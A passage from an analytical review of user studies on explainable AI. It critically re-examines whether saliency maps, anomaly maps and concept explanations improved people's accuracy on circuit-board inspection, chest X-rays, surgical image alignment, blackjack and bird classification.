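| X-rays: balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays: lesions found | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The gain in balanced accuracy was 7.7 points for boards (95% interval about 3 to 12) and 4.7 points for X-rays (about 1 to 8). Heatmaps did not slow people down in either experiment.

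With heatmaps, the factory workers relied on the AI more selectively. They followed 98.6% of its right predictions and overruled 96.9% of its wrong ones, compared with 93.5% and 86.4% for workers without heatmaps. Judging by the published scores, however, the AI was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms, so most of the benefit must have come from boards on which it was right. Workers without heatmaps missed an average of five of the 28 defects. Since the AI missed only two, it had flagged at least three of those five. The workers had apparently seen a low score, found nothing wrong and approved the board, when a heatmap would have shown them where to look.

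With heatmaps, the radiologists followed more of the AI's right predictions (82.1%, up from 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8%, down from 57.7%). The second change is based on only five X-rays and may be chance. Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement in their experiments partly to people overruling wrong predictions more often, but that happened only in the factory experiment. The radiologists improved because they raised fewer false alarms. Based on the published averages, they reported a lesion in about 32% of lesion-free X-rays when they had only the AI's score, and in about 23% when they also had heatmaps.

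Whether the radiologists beat the AI depends on the measure. The AI classified 45 of the 50 X-rays correctly (90%), while radiologists with heatmaps classified about 79% correctly. The radiologists had slightly higher balanced accuracy because they found more of the seven lesions. Finding more lesions matters because missing one usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan.

### What the successful maps had in common

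Expertise does not seem necessary for heatmaps to help. The factory workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience, but when the team repeated the task with online workers, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Medical training does not guarantee a benefit either, since Grad-CAM made no significant difference to doctors' overall accuracy in the chest X-ray study by Kayser's team.

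A better explanation may be that the maps helped when people could check what they were shown. A worker who looks at the right part of a circuit board can compare it with the faultless board and see that a component is missing. But looking harder at someone's eyes doesn't settle whether he is 40 or 50, and a layperson who looks at a dog's ears may not know which breed has ears like that.

The factory heatmaps were also a different kind of map, called anomaly maps, which mark places where a product differs from a faultless one. An anomaly map points to suspected faults more directly than a Grad-CAM map does, so it can show a worker where to look even if the worker has no idea how the AI works. The X-ray maps were ordinary explanations of the AI's score, but they too could show a radiologist which spot had raised the score and let her dismiss that spot.

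In Müller's review, saliency maps helped less often when people judged the image than when they judged the AI, so the factory result is unusual. To test whether showing workers where to look is enough, researchers could give one group boards on which an inspector had circled the places the maps highlight. If that group improved as much as workers given the maps, the benefit would not depend on explaining the AI.

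### Newer studies with an AI-only comparison

In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) studied how well people judge whether software has aligned an X-ray taken during surgery closely enough with an earlier 3D scan. Surgical teams need this check before drilling or placing an implant. Five people with engineering backgrounds were right 54.7% of the time alone, 71% with an AI's prediction, and 68.1% when they also saw a Grad-CAM map and a statement of how certain the AI was. They trusted the AI more with the explanation. The 3-point drop could easily be chance, because each person did only 12 tasks per condition and the margin of error, by a rough calculation, is about 20 points either way.

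In Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, a model suggested blackjack moves from pictures of playing cards. Its concept explanations listed the facts behind each suggestion, such as the player's card total. The 104 participants chose the best move more often with these explanations than with the suggestion alone (one-tailed p = 0.042, or about 0.08 in the more usual two-tailed test). They also agreed with its suggestions more often. Letting people edit the facts to see how the suggestion changed brought no significant further gain.

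Furby and colleagues also tested saliency maps with 12 skin specialists. Accuracy was 81.7% with maps and 75.0% without them (one-tailed p = 0.09). Both groups had concept explanations, so the comparison measures only what maps add to those.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit for eight professionals who marked brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. When they used the AI to check their finished work, their median performance at identifying individual events was about 30% better with explanations than without them, but they took longer. The explanations highlighted the signals that had influenced the AI and also showed its confidence scores and decision threshold, so the improvement can't be attributed to the highlighting alone.

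To separate the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its prediction, Cohen and colleagues recorded each person's answers to visual puzzles after they saw the prediction and again after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was wrong, people answered correctly 33.67% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The results show no sign that explanations helped when the AI was wrong, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

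The table lists the studies that report accuracy with and without an explanation. The figures for boards and X-rays are balanced accuracy, and those for ImageNet are estimates for unaltered photos.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI's answer or score | Person with explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 68% | 74% |
| Labels on ImageNet photos | – | 80.8% | 84.8% | up to 88.8% |
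| Circuit boards | – | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Chest X-rays | – | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Surgical image alignment | 54.7% | 76% | 71% | 68.1% |
| Blackjack, accurate model | 74.4% | 98.9% | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Blackjack, less accurate model | 74.4% | 81.3% | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Except on ImageNet, people who saw only the AI's answer or score did worse than the AI, because they overruled it too often when it was right. Where explanations helped, they mostly raised people's performance to about the AI's level or part of the way there. An explanation can do this just by making people agree with the AI more often, without showing them when it is wrong. Such an explanation would lead to worse decisions if the AI were less accurate than its user.

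Agreement with the AI is also a poor goal when people could be more accurate than it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations written by a language model, but lower with explanations designed to persuade.

### Predicting and deciding, measured together

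Most of these experiments measured people's decisions but not how well they predicted the model, so they can't show whether better prediction leads to better decisions. Ray's guessing game can't show this either. Buçinca and colleagues came closer by giving the same meal photos to 183 other people, who had to predict the AI's decision from its explanation.

People asked to predict the AI's decisions were right 64% of the time, whether the explanations they saw were similar meals or ingredient lists. But among people who made their own decisions, those shown similar meals were right 63% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 48% for those shown ingredient lists. Most people preferred similar meals when predicting and ingredient lists when deciding.

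Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict the AI must study its explanation, while people making their own decisions can skip that effort and accept the recommendation. This is plausible, but the prediction test was also weak. Participants saw the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always chose the true answer would have beaten the 64% average. With scores this low, the test could easily have missed a real difference between explanations.

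In *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), fifty online workers saw a photo of a bird with four Grad-CAM maps, each made for a different species, and no species names. They chose the map for the species they thought was correct and the map for the species they thought the model had predicted. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy on each choice.

| | Identified the model's prediction | Identified the correct species |
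|---|---|---|
| Model right | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| Model wrong | 53.6% | 26.4% |

When the model was wrong, workers recognised its prediction about half the time but did no better than chance at finding the correct species. Being able to partly predict the model did not lead them to better answers.

Another 50 workers saw one prediction at a time with its map and judged whether it was right. They believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations make people believe a model. But the experiment can't show whether the maps raised belief, because it had no group without maps. With the species names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. Without that comparison, HIVE also can't show whether a map that improves someone's predictions improves her decisions. Testing that would require the same people to do both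 tasks, some with maps and some without.
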